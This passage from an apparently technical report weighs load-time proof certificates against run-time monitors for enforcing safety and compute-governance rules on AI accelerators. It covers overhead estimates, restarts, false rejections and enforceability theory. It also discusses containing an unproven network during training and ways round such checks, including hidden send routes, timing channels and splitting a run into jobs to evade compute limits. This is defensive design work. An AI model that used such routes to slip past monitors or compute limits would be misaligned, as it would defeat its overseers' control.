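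If statements last 24 hours, a forged verdict can keep working for up to a day after the manager stops issuing them. If they last an hour, it can work for at most an hour, but a network failure longer than that prevents the hosts from loading any programs. The hosts also need a reliable clock, since otherwise an attacker could set the time back and use an old statement.

Withdrawing a verdict has no effect on a GPU kernel that is already running, so a training job could keep using the kernel for months. The operator also needs a rule for running jobs, such as stopping them at the next saved checkpoint and rechecking their GPU kernels.

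The new checker can recheck programs quickly if the host has kept their certificates. If the host stored only the verdicts, someone has to produce the proofs again or ask the suppliers for them. Typical eBPF certificates are small enough to be worth keeping.

Some checker bugs don't require the host to discard every cached result. If the bug affects only one proof rule, the host needs to recheck only the certificates that use that rule. If the bug only made the checker accept invalid proofs, old rejections remain correct. But if the bug could have let an attacker run code inside the checker, as the overflow in BCF's checker could, the attacker may also have altered the cache, so the host should discard all of it.

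### Rechecking only the part that changed

Changing a single instruction changes a program's hash, so the host has to check the whole program again. The host can avoid this by storing separate results for parts of the program.

Devanbu and colleagues designed such a scheme for Java, where each class is in its own file. Suppose a file assigns a value of type B to a variable of type A, and other files define both types. The assignment is valid only if B is a kind of A, which the checker can't tell from this file. It therefore signs the file with that condition attached as an obligation, which other files must meet. The signed file for B contains the matching commitment, a statement that the file guarantees. When the virtual machine links the files, it only has to match obligations with commitments.

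The same approach could work for a GPU kernel. Suppose thread *i* writes its result at position *f*(*i*) in an array of *n* numbers, and a separate function computes *f*. The main part is safe if *f*(*i*) is always between 0 and *n* − 1 and no two threads get the same position. These two conditions are the main part's obligations, and the proof for the function must establish them as commitments. If a developer changes *f*(*i*) from *i* to *n* − 1 − *i* to store the results in reverse order, both commitments still hold. The host checks a new proof for the function and reuses its earlier result for the main part. If the developer changes *f*(*i*) to *i* + 1, the last thread writes past the end of the array. The commitment to stay within the array then has no valid proof, so the host rejects the program.

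Compilers often remove these boundaries, though. ezyang (2025) notes in a blog post that `torch.compile` copies the body of a called function into the code that calls it. A small edit to that function may then change the machine code wherever the compiler copied it. Certifying the parts of a GPU kernel separately would therefore require the compiler to keep them separate, which could slow the program.

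It is easier to treat each GPU kernel as one part. If a developer edits one kernel out of 1,000, the other 999 keep their hashes and verdicts. When a model repeats a layer, `torch.compile` by default takes longer the more copies there are, but it can also compile the layer once and reuse the result. The host would then need only one verdict for each GPU kernel in that layer.

### What happens when a policy update empties the cache

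Suppose a cluster runs ten different jobs. Each uses the same 800 GPU kernels from a common library and 200 of its own, so there are 2,800 distinct kernels. Hashing a kernel and looking it up takes 0.1 milliseconds, and checking its certificate takes 30 milliseconds, about as long as the slowest check in Honeycomb.

If *K* is the number of GPU kernels in a job and *h* is the hit rate, the share of lookups that find an entry, the loading time is

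*K* × (0.1 + (1 − *h*) × 30) milliseconds.

On an ordinary day, recompilation might change 2% of a job's GPU kernels between starts. With the resulting hit rate of 98%, the 1,000 cache lookups take 0.1 seconds and the 20 checks take 0.6, for a total of 0.7 seconds. Without a cache, all 1,000 checks would take 30 seconds.

Now the operator changes the safety policy. Every key contains the policy version, so the hit rate drops to zero and the next job takes 30.1 seconds to load. The 800 library kernels are then in the cache, so the second job needs checks only for its own 200 and loads in 6.1 seconds. Once all ten jobs have started, the host has spent 84 seconds checking 2,800 certificates, and loading times return to normal.

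This assumes that the old certificates also prove the new verification conditions. If the new policy is stricter, some won't. Suppose 5% of the GPU kernels, or 140, need new proofs, including 40 from the common library. All ten jobs use those 40, so none can start until the proofs are ready. Attempting all 140 proofs at $2.26 each would cost about $316, but some kernels may need code changes first. The operator can avoid most of the disruption by publishing the new policy in advance, so that suppliers can send new certificates and the host can check them before the old policy ends.

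When the operator loosens a policy, the host can keep all its cached acceptances if the operator proves once that the old policy implies the new one. For example, if the operator increases a program's buffer from 800 bytes to 1,000, every program that stayed within 800 is still safe. The host should discard its cached rejections, because the new policy may allow some of those programs.

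## How does the cost of checking compare with the cost of a training run?

The cost of checking depends mostly on how often the host repeats the check. Suppose a job uses *K* distinct GPU kernels, the host needs *t* seconds to check one, and the job would take *T* seconds without any checking. If the host keeps no cache and checks every GPU kernel again after each of *r* restarts, checking adds this share to the length of the job:

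*K* × *t* × (1 + *r*) / *T*

With a cache that survives restarts, the host checks each binary only once, so *r* counts as zero. If the host checks a certificate at every launch, and the job makes *n* launches per second, the share is *n* × *t*. This share doesn't depend on the length of the job, because the total checking time grows in proportion to it.

The table uses assumed values of 2,000 GPU kernels, 0.1 seconds per check, and a run of 90 days (7.776 million seconds) on 10,000 chips. For a check at every launch, the assumed values are 20,000 launches per second on each chip and 12.5 microseconds per check, about as long as Keel takes on a typical eBPF certificate. All the chips are also assumed to wait while the host checks.

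| When the host checks | Time added | Share of the run | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once per binary | 200 seconds | 0.0026% | 556 |
| At every start, with 50 restarts | 10,200 seconds | 0.13% | 28,000 |
| At every launch | 22.5 days | 25% | 5.4 million |

The whole run takes 21.6 million chip-hours, which cost about $43 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. Checking each binary once costs about $1,100 of that, and checking at every launch costs almost $11 million. But the same 200 seconds adds two thirds to the running time of a five-minute job.

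### How wrong would the assumptions have to be?

Suppose an operator starts to care when checking takes 1% of a run. For a 90-day run, that is 77,760 seconds, or 389 times the 200 seconds in the first row. If only one value changes, checking would reach 1% of the run at about 778,000 GPU kernels, 39 seconds per check, 388 restarts without a cache, or a job length of 5.6 hours.

The estimate for the number of GPU kernels is very unlikely to be that far off. *TaxBreak* (Vellaisamy, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) traced four language models generating text on a single GPU and found between 76 and 223 different kernel names per model. The DeepSeek-V4 training step in *SLAI T-Rex* used about 101 types of operation. Versions of a kernel compiled for different sizes can share a name, so the number of binaries may be higher, but 2,000 looks like a generous guess.

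A check could well take 39 seconds if the host has to run an analysis tool instead of reading a certificate. Volta, one such tool, needed about two minutes to check a matrix multiplication. Even at two minutes each, checking 200 GPU kernels would take 6.7 hours, or 0.3% of the 90-day training run.

The other two values could easily be wrong by enough to matter. Many jobs run for less than 5.6 hours, and large jobs can restart more than 388 times.

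Checking a certificate at every launch takes 25 times as long as the 1% limit allows. At 20,000 launches per second, each check would have to finish within half a microsecond, and Keel takes longer than that just to copy the certificate and set up. Comparing launch preconditions is fast enough, since Honeycomb does it in about 0.04 microseconds.

### Restarts in real training runs

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a more recent Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs, or about nine a day for the whole job if each server holds eight GPUs.

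Training jobs restart because of code changes and debugging as well as hardware failures. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a job on 1,000 GPUs that started 28 times in ten days, partly because engineers kept adjusting the training method and adding faster GPU kernels. *BootSeer* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2025) describes a more extreme case, also from ByteDance, in which a job on 4,864 GPUs went through 26 full starts and 6 partial ones in 21 hours. Ten of the full starts were for debugging.

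| Run | Starts | Time added by an uncached 200-second check at each start |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 1,000 GPUs | 28 in 10 days | 0.6% |
| Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 420 in 54 days | 1.8% |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | about 9 a day | 2.1% |
| ByteDance, 4,864 GPUs | 32 in 21 hours | 8.5% |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs | one every 18 minutes | 18.5% |

Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs lost only 3 to 5% of its time to failures, so another 2.1% would be a noticeable increase.

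The last row comes from Salpekar and colleagues' estimate of a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. With the usual method, every GPU stops after a failure and recovery takes up to 10 minutes. A 10-minute recovery leaves 8 minutes of training out of every 18, or 44%. An uncached 200-second check would cut that to less than 5 minutes, or 26%. To reduce the lost time, Salpekar and colleagues restart only the group of GPUs in which the failure happened while the others keep training, which raises the effective training time to 80%. A slow check would then keep a few thousand GPUs idle for longer, but the rest could continue training.

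A cache avoids most of this work, but a separate cache on each machine may not be enough. After a hardware failure, the job often continues on a replacement server whose cache is empty, and all the other servers wait while it checks 2,000 GPU kernels. To prevent this, the servers can share verdicts, or the replacement can do its checks in advance. ByteDance already keeps spare servers that install their software and test themselves, then sleep until a failure. They could also check certificates during that setup.

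### Launch rates in training and inference

The training step in *SLAI T-Rex* made about 5,200 launches per second of computation. The rate over the whole step was probably lower, because the chips also spent a lot of time communicating.

Launch rates can be much higher when a model generates text. Vellaisamy and colleagues ran models on one H100 GPU with a 512-token prompt. A small conventional model made 850 launches in 22 milliseconds. A mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, made 13,741 in 260.5 milliseconds. The table shows how much three kinds of work at each launch would add at these rates. The 8 microseconds is the time Honeycomb takes to send each launch request through its security monitor.

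| Launches per second | Compare preconditions (0.04 microseconds) | Use a security monitor (8 microseconds) | Check a certificate (12.5 microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,200 (DeepSeek-V4 training) | 0.02% | 4% | 6.5% |
| 20,000 (assumed) | 0.08% | 16% | 25% |
| 38,600 (conventional model, inference) | 0.15% | 31% | 48% |
| 52,700 (mixture of experts, inference) | 0.21% | 42% | 66% |

The actual slowdown may be smaller if the checks run on the CPU, which can queue launches before the GPU is ready for them. At 5,200 launches per second, the CPU has an average of 192 microseconds for each. Vellaisamy and colleagues measured about 13.7 microseconds of CPU work per launch for a small model, so the CPU would usually have time for a 12.5-microsecond check as well.

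But averages don't show long series of very short GPU kernels. In the DeepSeek-V4 step, 58% of the launches finished in less than 20 microseconds, while the CPU would then need 26 microseconds for each. The GPU would run out of work during such a series. The problem is worse for the mixture-of-experts model, because its GPU already spends much of its time waiting for the CPU.

Triton already checks at every launch whether it needs to recompile the GPU kernel. According to *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025), this check and other software work add 100 to 300 microseconds per launch. Developers avoid the delay with CUDA graphs, which record a series of launches and replay them with one command. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) explains that when all array sizes are fixed, one graph can cover the forward and backward passes of a whole training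 step.

A host could check the launch preconditions when the software records the graph. Sizes and addresses stay the same in every replay, so the host would not need to recheck them unless someone alters the graph or frees the memory. It would still have to recheck preconditions about the data, such as that a list contains no duplicates.

But graphs don't suit every job. The system in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reserves a fixed amount of space for the tokens that each GPU receives. If too many arrive, it deletes the graph, repeats the batch with ordinary launches, and records a new graph in the next step. The host would then have to check the launch preconditions again. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a conflict between graphs and pipelined training, in which several batches are in progress at once. Each batch needs its own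 memory, but a graph always uses the same addresses, so using graphs safely requires extra copying and memory.

Developers can also combine many GPU kernels into one. *FlashMoE* (2025) runs a mixture-of-experts forward pass in a single kernel launch, while other systems use up to 550. But the combined kernel has to coordinate calculation and communication internally, which probably makes it much harder to prove safe.

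### Checking while the job starts up

Most of the check can run while a large job does its other start-up work. Li and colleagues timed a start on 11,520 GPUs. Launching the worker processes took 21 seconds, setting up the model 41 seconds, loading the saved checkpoint 193 seconds, and preparing the data 18.5 seconds. Servers have spare computing capacity during this time, so running the 200-second check while the checkpoint loads would add only 7 seconds. If the check started when the worker processes launched, it might add nothing.

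The host can also check several GPU kernels at once. The servers in Li and colleagues' tests had 192 processor cores each. If 100 cores shared the work evenly, the check would take about 2 seconds.

But a host can check only GPU kernels that already exist. Salpekar and colleagues found that the first training step after a restart can take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step, partly because the software compiles code during that step. The host can't check a newly compiled kernel until it has been compiled, unless the compiler's output is already cached.

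In most large jobs, every server also has to wait for the slowest one. During one start on 1,440 servers, most finished installing their software within 60 seconds, but a few took up to 92. Downloads can cause longer delays. When more than 1,000 servers requested the same package at once, the central system limited its traffic, and a download that normally took 6 seconds took up to 90. Another job failed to start because of a similar limit. Downloading certificates to every server at each start could cause the same problems, even if checking them was very fast.

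### Slower GPU kernels and delayed changes

The formulas count only the time spent checking. At KernelArmor's average of $2.26 per GPU kernel, one attempt to prove all 2,000 safe would cost about $4,500. That is about four times the cost of checking them once, but only 0.01% of the assumed cost of the run. Failed attempts and changes to the code would raise the cost of proving.

Slower programs could use much more chip time than checking does. In KernelArmor's optimisation experiment, the verified programs kept an average of 99% of the speedup. If requiring proofs made an entire 90-day run 1% slower, the run would take almost 22 hours longer. On 10,000 chips, that is 216,000 chip-hours, nearly 400 times as many as checking each binary once would use.

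Waiting for a proof also delays improvements. If a new GPU kernel would speed up training by 5% but arrives a day late, the operator loses about 5% of a day, or 12,000 chip-hours on 10,000 chips. Such improvements can add up. In *SLAI T-Rex*, new GPU kernels and other changes raised the share of peak chip speed used in training from 11.67% to 34.22%.

A long run can often continue while someone looks for a proof. ByteDance holds back non-urgent code changes until the next failure, or for 24 hours at most. A proof attempt of 10 to 25 minutes will usually fit into that time. But for an urgent fix, ByteDance stops the job immediately. If 10,000 chips then sat idle for 24 minutes waiting for a proof, the run would lose 4,000 chip-hours.

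Checking adds proportionally more time to short experiments. *AutoKernel* (2026) describes an AI agent, set up by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, that changes a training script, runs it for five minutes, and keeps the change if it helps. The agent ran 700 experiments in two days on one GPU. Checking 2,000 GPU kernels before each experiment would add 39 hours in total. A cache would eliminate most of that, and such a small job would probably use far fewer kernels. But if every experiment needed a new proof that took 24 minutes, doing the proofs one after another would take 280 hours.

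The agent could test other ideas while it waits. A separate machine that doesn't require certificates, like one used for automatic tuning, may be a poor substitute when an agent optimises GPU kernels for a large training run. *SLAI T-Rex* presents such an agent and argues that it has to work with the array sizes and memory limits of the real job. Tests of single kernels are not enough, so the separate machine would need to reproduce those conditions.

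### What false rejections cost

Even a low rate of false rejections can block many jobs, because a job needs the host to accept every one of its GPU kernels. If the host wrongly rejects each kernel with probability *p*, independently of the others, it accepts all *K* kernels in a job with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* = 0.1% and *K* = 2,000, only 13.5% of jobs would pass. For 99% to pass with the same *K*, the host could wrongly reject only about one kernel in 200,000.

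A job is more likely to pass on later starts because the host has already accepted most of its GPU kernels. If 20 are new, the job passes 98% of the time. But if a checker for GPU kernels were as sensitive to harmless code changes as the current Linux check is, a compiler update could put all 2,000 kernels at risk of rejection again.

If 10,000 chips sit idle for an hour while engineers deal with a false rejection, the delay wastes 10,000 chip-hours, 18 times as many as it takes to check each binary once. The operator can reduce this risk by checking binaries before reserving the chips and by keeping older, certified versions as a fallback. ByteDance's system already returns to an earlier version of the code when other repairs fail. Wan and colleagues report that doing so resolved 9.2% of failures in 19 large jobs.

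Correctly rejecting a program can save time. In one month, ByteDance's jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs had 62 illegal memory accesses, 41 of them caused by users' code. One possible cause is a GPU kernel that handles varying text lengths incorrectly. A memory-safety proof could catch such a mistake before the job starts. Recovery at this scale often takes more than 10 minutes, or about 1,700 chip-hours on 10,000 chips. Preventing one such crash would save about three times as many chip-hours as it takes to check every binary once.

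Koska and colleagues worry more about GPU kernels that finish normally but give wrong results, because the error can go unnoticed through an entire training run. Only a proof that the results are correct would prevent this.

### Putting the checker on the chip

The checking times above come from software on ordinary server processors, so they don't show how much chip area a hardware checker would need. That area would be unavailable for training even when there was nothing to check. If the checker took up 0.1% of the chip and training slowed in proportion, a 90-day run would take about 2.2 hours longer, which is 39 times as long as the 200-second check.

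A small separate processor would take up no area on the accelerator but would probably be slower. If it took 100 times as long as a server processor, checking 2,000 GPU kernels would take 5.6 hours. That would be acceptable once before a 90-day run, especially if the operator did it the day before. Repeating the check after every restart would not work, because Llama 3's training was interrupted about every three hours, and the next interruption would usually come before the check had finished. Memory may be less of a problem, since Keel needs only about 13 kilobytes for a typical eBPF certificate, but certificates for GPU kernels could need much more.

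## Which properties can be settled before a program starts, and which cannot?

A load-time check adds little overhead to a long training run, but it works only for rules that depend on the program itself, such as a rule that the program must stay inside its buffer. Whether a program trains a dangerous model depends largely on data that isn't available to the checker. The operator usually needs a run-time monitor to enforce rules about that data, though monitors also have limits.

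### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and stop the program. He treats each run as a sequence of steps that may be infinite.

A safety property is a rule that something bad never happens, which is a narrower sense of "safety" than in "safety policy". Any run that breaks such a rule breaks it after a finite number of steps, and nothing the program does later can undo the violation. "Never write past byte 800" is a safety property because one write past byte 800 breaks it permanently.

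A liveness property is a rule that something good eventually happens, such as "the program eventually returns a result". After any finite number of steps the program might still return one, so a monitor can never conclude that the program has broken the rule.

Schneider proves that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. One of his examples is a program that may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs to remember just one bit:

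```
state := 0
before each file read:  state := 1
before each send:       if state = 1, stop the program
```

Some important rules are not safety properties. Suppose a program must not reveal a secret bit, and it sends a 0. Whether this reveals anything depends on what the program would have sent if the bit had been different, but the monitor observes only one run. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after reading, but that rule also blocks harmless messages.

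A monitor cannot enforce every safety property. "No user waits more than ten seconds" is a safety property because once a user has waited eleven seconds, nothing the program does later can undo the violation. But the monitor can't stop time from passing, and stopping the program doesn't help the user. Schneider notes that the monitor could enforce the rule if it limited the number of program steps instead of seconds.

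A proof can settle some of these cases because it covers all possible runs. In the array loop, for example, *n* − *i* is a whole number that falls by 1 in each iteration and never goes below 0, so the loop must end. For the secret bit, a proof can show that any two runs that differ only in that bit send the same messages.

### Checking, monitoring and rewriting

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitoring with two methods applied before a program runs. These are static analysis, which accepts or rejects the program, and program rewriting, which changes it so that it can no longer break the rule.

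A static analysis is defined here as one that gives the right answer for every program in a finite time. The rule "finishes within 100 steps" can be checked this way because a program can read at most 100 input symbols in 100 steps, so the analysis can simulate it on every input of that length. But if there are two possible symbols, that means 2^100 inputs, or about 10^30, so a decidable rule may still be impractical to check.

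No static analysis can correctly decide, for every program, whether it ever writes to the boot sector, the part of a disk from which a computer starts. Take any program that doesn't use the disk, and add a write to the boot sector at its end. The new program breaks the rule "never writes to the boot sector" exactly when the original program finishes. An analysis that always gave the right answer would therefore solve the halting problem, which asks whether an arbitrary program ever finishes, and Turing proved that no algorithm can solve it. A monitor can enforce the rule without predicting what a program will do, because it stops the program when it is about to write to the boot sector.

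Rewriting can enforce some rules that a monitor cannot. Suppose a program must behave exactly as if a secret file did not exist. To detect a violation, a monitor would have to compare the actual run with a hypothetical one in which the file did not exist. A rewriter can change the program so that every directory listing omits the file. This hides the file from programs that would have used it, without changing how other programs behave.

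A monitor can also detect a violation too late. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends out a resource and can't take it back by force. When a program announces that it has finished with the resource, the service lends it to another program. If the first program then uses the resource again, the monitor detects this only when both programs are already using it. The announcement commits the program to not using the resource again, so it helps to have a proof that it never will.

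In theory, a monitor with the same information about a program can enforce everything that static analysis can, because it could run the same analysis before the program's first real step. In practice, the timing of detection matters a great deal. A load-time check rejects a training program before it has used any computation, whereas a monitor might stop it after it has run for two months.

### Why undecidability does not rule out certificates

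The checker only has to decide whether a particular certificate proves a particular verification condition, which it can always do in finite time. If it had to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe, the halting problem would mean that it couldn't always reach an answer. Hamlen and colleagues point out that some policies are undecidable for code alone but decidable for code together with a proof.

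The supplier has to find the proof, and the host refuses any program that comes without one, even if the program is safe. Here is an extreme example, for an imaginary machine that can handle numbers of any size:

```
for each even number k from 4 upwards:
    if k is not the sum of two primes, write past the end of the buffer
```

According to Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is true, the program never makes the forbidden write. A supplier who can't prove the conjecture can't certify the program as it stands, but can add a bounds check just before the write. The proof then takes a few steps and doesn't involve prime numbers.

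Real computers have finite memory, so nothing about them is strictly undecidable. A checker could in principle go through every state the machine can be in. But an 800-byte buffer alone can hold 2^6400 different values, a number with 1,927 digits, so in practice the checker still needs a proof.

### What the truth of a property depends on

The host can settle a question only once it has the information that determines the answer. The table shows how early the host can check several rules that an operator or regulator might want.

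| Rule | What determines whether it holds | Earliest moment to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The program stays inside a fixed 800-byte buffer | the code | load time |
| The program contains no instruction for sending data to another chip | the code | load time |
| The program always finishes | the code, if the proof covers every input | load time |
| One job does at most 10^21 arithmetic operations | the code and the sizes | launch, once all the sizes are known |
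| One job sends at most a terabyte to other chips | the code and the sizes | launch, once all the sizes are known |
| The training data contain no pathogen research | the data | when the data arrive |
| The trained model refuses certain requests | the final weights and the requests | after training, if at all |
| All of a company's jobs together stay below a compute limit | a record of its other jobs | while the jobs run |
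| Only approved chips take part | the other chips and their connections | when chips connect, and again if anything changes |

Load-time certificates work best for properties that depend only on the code. A checker can show that a program lacks a certain instruction by looking through its machine code, as long as the program can't create new code later. Certifying memory bounds often also requires a condition on sizes that must hold when the program starts.

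A limit on arithmetic also depends on the sizes. Multiplying an *M* × *K* matrix by a *K* × *N* matrix in the usual way takes about 2*MNK* operations. A certificate could prove at load time that a GPU kernel never exceeds this number, whatever the sizes. At launch, the host only has to insert the actual values. If all three are 4,096, the limit is about 137 billion operations.

But a job consists of many launches, all requested by a program on the CPU. To limit the whole job in advance, the host also needs a proof about the number and sizes of those launches. This is easy if the program trains for exactly 10,000 steps. If it trains until the error falls below 1%, the number of steps depends on the data, and the code and sizes may give no useful limit.

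### One program and two datasets

A small example shows why a load-time check cannot settle rules about data and trained models. The model below has a single weight, *w*, and receives only requests for help making a poison. It refuses them if *w* is positive and answers them if *w* is negative. In the training data, a label of 1 means "refuse" and a label of −1 means "answer".

```
w := 0
for each of the 10 labels y in the data:
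    w := w + (y - w)/2
```

Each step moves *w* halfway towards the label. If all ten labels are 1, *w* ends at about 0.999 and the model refuses. If all ten are −1, *w* ends at about −0.999 and the model answers. The program has the same machine code, sizes, number of operations and hash in both cases, so a checker that reads only the code and the sizes can't allow one run and forbid the other.

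Hamlen and colleagues distinguish between a mechanism that lacks the computing power to detect a violation and one that lacks the information to do so. The two datasets are an example of missing information, so neither a faster checker nor a better proof would help.

If the host also has the data, it can test some precise rules, such as that no document is on a list of banned documents. Predicting what the trained model will do is much harder. In the small example, a few lines of algebra give the final value of *w*. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for a large network, so the practical way to find the final weights is to run the training. Even then, the model's behaviour depends on requests it has not yet received.

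The rule must also be precise enough for a proof that a program follows it. Tegmark and Omohundro give "don't drive humanity extinct" as an example of a complex requirement, and suggest starting with easier ones, such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials.

A compute limit across many jobs also cannot be settled before a program starts, but for a different reason. A company could divide a large training run into ten jobs, each loading the weights saved by the previous one. Every job could come with a valid proof that it stays below the limit, even though the ten together use almost ten times that amount. A proof about one job cannot rule this out, because that job's code does not include the other nine.

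A program's code also cannot establish facts about the other chips in a job. The program may receive the number 64 as the size of its group, but its code doesn't show whether 64 chips are connected, who owns them, or whether one of them passes the results on to a thousand others.

An interpreter is a program that carries out instructions it receives as data, so almost any question about its behavior can depend on that data. A certificate may prove that the interpreter never leaves its own memory, whatever it runs. But if the policy also restricts what the interpreted program does, the host has to check that program when it arrives or monitor it as it runs. Software that runs neural networks is similar, because the weights largely determine what the certified code computes.

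### How to leave less for the monitor

An operator can sometimes replace a rule that is hard to settle in advance with a stricter one that is easy. For example, if a program trains until the error falls below 1%, the operator could also require it to stop after 10,000 steps. The host can then calculate a limit before the job starts. Hamlen and colleagues describe enforcing "eventually finishes" by accepting only programs that finish within 100 steps. The host would then also reject good programs that need more than 100 steps.

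For other rules, a single test at launch may be enough. For example, the host can hash a dataset and compare the result with a list of approved hashes, which is easier than judging the dataset's content. At one gigabyte per second, hashing 10 terabytes takes about 2.8 hours on one processor core, or 100 seconds if 100 cores share the work. The certificate would also have to prove that the program trains only on the data the host has hashed. A match shows only that somebody approved the dataset, so it is no more reliable than that person's inspection. The method also doesn't work for data that the job collects or generates as it runs.

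When neither method works, the operator can require a program with a monitor built into it. A load-time certificate then proves that the program can't avoid the monitor. For a compute limit, the monitor could be as simple as this:

```
before each training step:
    if used + cost > limit, stop the job
    used := used + cost
```

Suppose each step takes at most 2 × 10^18 operations and the limit is 10^24. The monitor then allows 500,000 steps, and it needs only one comparison and two additions for each. The certificate has to prove four things:

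- The program can't start a training step without going through these lines.
- Nothing else in the program can change `used`, `cost` or `limit`.
- A step never takes more than `cost` operations.
- The additions can't wrap around to a small number.

None of this depends on the data, so the host can settle it before training starts, apart from testing the sizes at launch. The host can't know in advance how many steps the job will take, so the monitor handles that. To set a combined limit on several jobs, the host must keep `used` from one job to the next, in a place where the operator can't reset it or restore an old copy. That storage becomes part of the trusted computing base.

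Schneider describes prototypes for Intel processors and Java that insert monitors into existing programs. The prototypes add variables that only the inserted code can use and remove tests that the surrounding code makes unnecessary. The user has to trust the tool that makes these changes. With a certificate, the host could check the finished program instead of trusting the tool, as Necula and Lee did for the packet filters with inserted memory checks.

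A built-in monitor still misses anything its designers forgot to include. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that a rule against sending has to cover them all. On an accelerator, these might include writing to memory that another chip can read, or saving a file that another job opens later. A valid proof that the program never uses the official "send" function would be of little use if these other routes stayed open.

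To enforce a rule about which chips take part, the monitor could ask each chip for a signed reply before opening a connection. The certificate would prove that the program uses only connections opened in this way. But the signature identifies the chip at the other end only if nobody has stolen its key, and no proof about the program can establish that.

### Rex: static checks where possible

*Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) divides properties in a similar way for programs that run inside the Linux kernel. Rex is an alternative to eBPF in which programmers write in a restricted part of Rust, a language whose compiler rules out many memory errors. A small run-time system handles the properties the compiler can't settle.

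| Property | Before the program runs | While it runs |
|---|---|---|
| It uses only permitted memory | Rust's rules cover memory of known size | bounds checks cover memory of variable size |
| It treats data as the correct type | the compiler checks the types | a size test covers raw bytes, such as network packets, that the program converts into structured data |
| It releases locks and other resources | the compiler inserts the release | after an error, Rex releases everything on a list it has kept |
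| It doesn't overflow its stack (the memory for function calls) | the compiler adds up the memory needed | if functions call themselves or the compiler can't tell which function comes next, Rex tests before each call |
| It finishes | no check | a timer stops programs that run too long |

The stack rule shows this division most clearly. If the compiler can follow every call, it calculates the most stack memory the program could need, and the program runs without stack tests. Otherwise, the compiler inserts a test before each function call, and Rex stops the program if it has used more than four of its eight pages of stack memory (a page is 4 kilobytes). The other four pages leave room for operating-system functions and cleanup.

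Jia and colleagues enforce termination at run time instead of proving it in advance. A timer on each processor core regularly interrupts whatever is running and checks how long the program has been running. If it has run for too long, Rex changes the address at which it will resume to that of the clean-up code. If the program is in the middle of an operating-system function, Rex waits for that function to return, because stopping there could leave the system in a bad state. A monitor can enforce this time limit by stopping the program, but stopping it would not fulfil a promise to serve every user within ten seconds.

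Jia and colleagues designed Rex to avoid the false rejections of the existing Linux check. In three popular eBPF projects, they found 72 code changes that developers made only because the check had rejected a safe program. In 27 of these, the developers split up a program that was too large or complex for the check. A cache for web data needed seven eBPF programs with 513 lines of C. The Rex version has 326 lines of Rust and handled 1.98 million requests per second on eight cores, compared with 1.92 million for the eBPF version. Moving some checks to run time therefore didn't slow this program down overall, although Rex was slower in several small tests of single operations.

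Rex relies on the Rust compiler for static checks instead of using certificates, so the host has to trust the compiler. Jia and colleagues assume that programmers make mistakes but are not malicious. An accelerator that accepts programs from untrusted suppliers would need a certificate for everything that Rex leaves to the compiler, but the division between static and run-time checks could stay the same.

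### Training a network that nobody has proved safe

Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful hardware to run only provably safe programs, but they also want neural networks to discover the knowledge that goes into those programs. The blogger Bayesian Investor objects that these goals seem to conflict. Training a network means running it repeatedly before anyone has proved anything about it. The blogger's first reaction was that the proposal would make it impossible to train new AI systems on high-end GPUs.

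Bayesian Investor also suggests the best reply. One could prove that no information about the network leaves the training run except through the process that checks its safety, rather than prove that the network is harmless. This rule concerns the training program, so a proof of it could hold whatever the weights turn out to be. The two datasets from the small example would then not matter at load time, because the program could train either model but neither could leave the training run without passing a further check.

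This reply seems right in principle, but the rule is very demanding. A monitor can't exactly enforce a rule about information flow, so the host would need a proof that covers every way information can leave the run. That includes indirect ways such as the time a step takes, which Necula and Lee's model of the processor left out. Even a job's ordinary progress reports can release up to 2 megabytes of information that depends on the network, if it reports its error as a 4-byte number after each of 500,000 steps. A workable policy would probably have to allow a small, fixed amount of information to leave instead of none.

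Bayesian Investor notes that such strict isolation would also make research harder, because people could not test an unsafe network to find out why its safety proof had failed. The blogger thinks Tegmark and Omohundro play down this problem, but still gives the strategy about a 50% chance of significantly reducing AI risk if the whole world agreed to require it.

Isolation is most plausible when the network learns from a fixed dataset. If it learns by browsing the web, running code on other machines or talking to people, it has to send information out during training. The operator then needs a monitor on each outside connection, and a certificate can prove only that the network cannot bypass the monitors.

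## What does continuous monitoring cost in throughput?

If a load-time check can't determine whether a program follows a rule, a monitor has to check it while the program runs. How much this reduces throughput depends on how often the monitor runs, how long each check takes, and whether the program has to wait for the result.

Suppose a program would take *T* seconds on its own, and the monitor makes *f* checks per second of that time, each lasting *c* seconds. If the program waits for every check, the run takes

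*T* × (1 + *f* × *c*) seconds.

A 1-second check after every 10-second training step adds 10% to the running time. A check that takes only half a nanosecond adds 50% if it runs on each of a billion memory accesses per second. Throughput falls by a smaller percentage than running time rises. For example, a program that takes 25% longer gets 20% less done per hour.

Now suppose the monitor has its own hardware and checks each step while the program carries out the next one. The program has *N* steps of *s* seconds each. If a check is no longer than a step, only the last check adds any time, and the run takes *N* × *s* + *c*. If a check takes longer than a step, the monitor sets the pace and the run takes *s* + *N* × *c*. The added time in both cases is

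*c* + (*N* − 1) × max(0, *c* − *s*).

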